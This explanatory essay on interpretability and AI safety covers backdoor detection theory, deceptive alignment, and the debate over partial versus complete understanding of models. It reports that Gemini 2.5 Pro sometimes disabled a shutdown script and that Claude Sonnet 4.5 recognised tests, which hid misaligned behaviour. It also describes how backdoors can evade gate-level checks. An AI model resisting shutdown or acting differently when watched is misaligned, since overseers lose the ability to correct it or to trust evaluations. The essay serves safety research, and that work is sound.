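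This reasoning applies to a verifier that sees only the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the company could instead prove that it ran the training correctly, with random numbers it didn't choose. They also discuss neutralising a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input. That works only if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger changes an input. An output limiter on the unexplained part, like the one in the section on combining guarantees, also works without anyone knowing whether that part contains a backdoor.

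### Catching the trigger at run time

Detection may be easier while the model is running, because the defender can examine the particular input that triggers the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a model and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
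3. The attacker changes the model's answer on the trigger, and may change its answers on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the changed model with its trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw is essential. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make the two cases impossible to tell apart.

A defender with unlimited computation can win almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs on which the backdoor changes the model's answer, is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the available models can give yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender's chance of failure is 1,000 × 0.000001, or 0.1%, give or take a constant factor. If d is a billion, ε has to be much smaller than one in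 a billion. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so this theorem gives little assurance against a one-in-a-million backdoor in them.

If the defender has limited computation, an efficient defence exists for any kind of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But for logical circuits in general, no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist. One of these tools scrambles a circuit so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from.

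Christiano and colleagues also found a defence that uses the model's mechanism. A decision tree reaches its answer by applying a series of tests to the input. Singling out a rare input takes an unusually long series, so when all inputs are equally likely, the defender can flag any input that takes a long path through the tree.

More complex models may not have such an obvious sign. Thomas Read found a logical formula and an altered version of it that disagree on only one input, which is one in about a billion if there are 30 true-or-false variables. On random inputs, each gate in the altered formula receives every possible pattern at least one time in eight. The rare input therefore produces no unusual pattern at any single gate, and a defender who checked the gates one at a time would miss it. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals the rare condition.

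*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that whether a backdoor can stay hidden also depends on how the attacker plants it. Suppose the attacker can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. A defender who has the weights, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can then reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Repeating the training is enough, because the attack could have worked only if that training could learn the rule. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

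But the defender's examples have to include triggers, which are hard to find if the behaviour is rare. Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem.

### Behaviour that arises in training

Harmful behaviour can also arise without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training.

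The analogy is imperfect in ways that both help and hurt the defender. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, and the developer can study the whole training process, including the data. But the trigger depends on the training data and the model's architecture instead of being drawn at random, so the theorems that guarantee a defence don't apply. Christiano and colleagues are also wary of defences that learn a cleaner copy of the model, since a similar learning process produced the deception. They are more hopeful about methods that find the mechanism by which a model detects that it is in training, but they know of few examples.

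The impossibility theorems are therefore weak evidence that ordinary models contain undetectable behaviour. They are better evidence that we should not expect a general test that can rule out hidden harmful behaviour in any finished model, whoever trained it.

### Is partial understanding worth having?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI isn't used in some high-stakes settings because its opacity prevents developers from fully setting limits on its behaviour. Better interpretability could help them set those limits. A common argument is that interpretability is also the main hope for detecting deception, because a deceptive model can say whatever its evaluators want to hear, but faking its internal computation should be much harder.

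Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda's main objection is that failing to find deception is weak evidence of its absence. Current tools miss things, and nobody knows whether an analyst would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule out deception. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner part, but isn't sure.

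Nanda still values interpretability as one of several safeguards. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but up to 10% if their failures overlap. Methods based on a model's internals are useful partly because they may fail in different cases from methods based only on its outputs.

In the discussion of Nanda's post, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and would not need to prove the rest harmless. Another replied that existing explanations cover more like 20% to 50% of the small parts they address. A third worried that a stand-in for the original model could carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its features, and that many individually sensible rules could combine in unexpected ways.

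Deleting the unexplained part would make a limit on its influence unnecessary, but Bushnaq and colleagues' results suggest that current models would then be much less capable.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team explains that it has given up on near-complete reverse engineering for now and instead works on specific safety problems where it can measure success. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and it now thinks reducing their error was a poor goal because nobody knew how small the error had to be. In tests on practical tasks, the autoencoders helped researchers discover unexpected things about a model. The team had predicted that detectors built from the autoencoders' features would generalise better to new kinds of input, but they mostly didn't.

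The margin described in the first section shows how small the largest possible error, rather than the average error, must be to certify a decision.

The pragmatic approach also favours the simplest method that works. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explained one worrying behaviour without any analysis of the model's internals, but it didn't show that the model had no others.

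*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability against simpler methods rewards whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should pursue open-ended science, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers in the previous section, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) for two reasons. First, researchers may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which of several explanations is right, for example when a model might be scheming. Gao compares understanding a model's internals to fixing a program with a debugger, which shows its internal state, instead of printing a few values at a time. Second, future models may be very different, and researchers who know why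 a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working.

Gao points to progress since the 26-head indirect-object circuit. In weight-sparse models, researchers can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. But Gao also says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones.

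One reader replied that complete understanding is unattainable because no person can keep all the details of a large model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, the reader argued, someone would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The reader had once hoped that less rigorous explanations would be nearly as good, but backup components like those in GPT-2 had made them less hopeful.

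Another reader defended Gao's goal by arguing that if developers use a partial interpretability method to select or train models, they may end up with models whose bad behaviour the method can't detect. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of that behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a similar goal and describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. ARC wants explanations that predict how a model will behave in new conditions, such as whether it tells the truth only when it classifies its situation as training. The objection about human memory doesn't apply to these explanations because they are meant for algorithms to use, but they would still have to capture rare structure.

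### What could a safety argument claim?

Partial understanding can be enough to show that a safety claim is wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

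In the audit, the researchers didn't need a complete account of the model to discover that the 0% was misleading. But the true rate of misaligned behaviour could be higher than 8%, because the intervention only partly solved the problem and the tests could reveal only the kinds of misbehaviour they were designed to provoke.

A developer who claims that a model is safe needs to say exactly what the evidence covers. "We understand 99% of the model" could mean 99% of its weights, of its average performance or of its influence on particular outputs, and none of these limits what the other 1% can do. A more useful claim would be that, for every prompt in a given set, the model will not call the payment tool, whatever the unexplained part does within its proved limit. The developer would also have to disclose any step that relies on testing rather than proof. The claim covers only payments, so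 the model could still deceive a user.

A reader of Gao's essay asked whether researchers might find explanations that each hold for a small region of inputs, but no single explanation that holds for all inputs. A certificate could still combine these explanations, with a separate proof for each region, as long as the regions together cover the whole declared domain.

Suppose that proofs cover 70% of the prompts people send, and the developer tests three million random prompts from the other 30% without finding a forbidden payment. The developer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million on the uncovered prompts, and therefore below 0.3 in a million over all prompts. Without any proofs, three million tests would give an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a million, so the proofs reduce the limit by a factor of about three. Proofs that covered 99% of prompts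 would reduce it by a factor of 100.

These figures assume that people keep sending similar prompts. An attacker would search the uncovered prompts for a failure, so the average would offer little protection. The developer could reject every prompt outside the declared domain, much as Cheng and colleagues' monitor raises a warning when a driving network's activations leave their recorded ranges. The guarantee would then hold against an attacker too, but the model would refuse 30% of ordinary requests. With current methods it would refuse far more, since even for a single circuit, Somani's certificate covered only 1,280 prompts.
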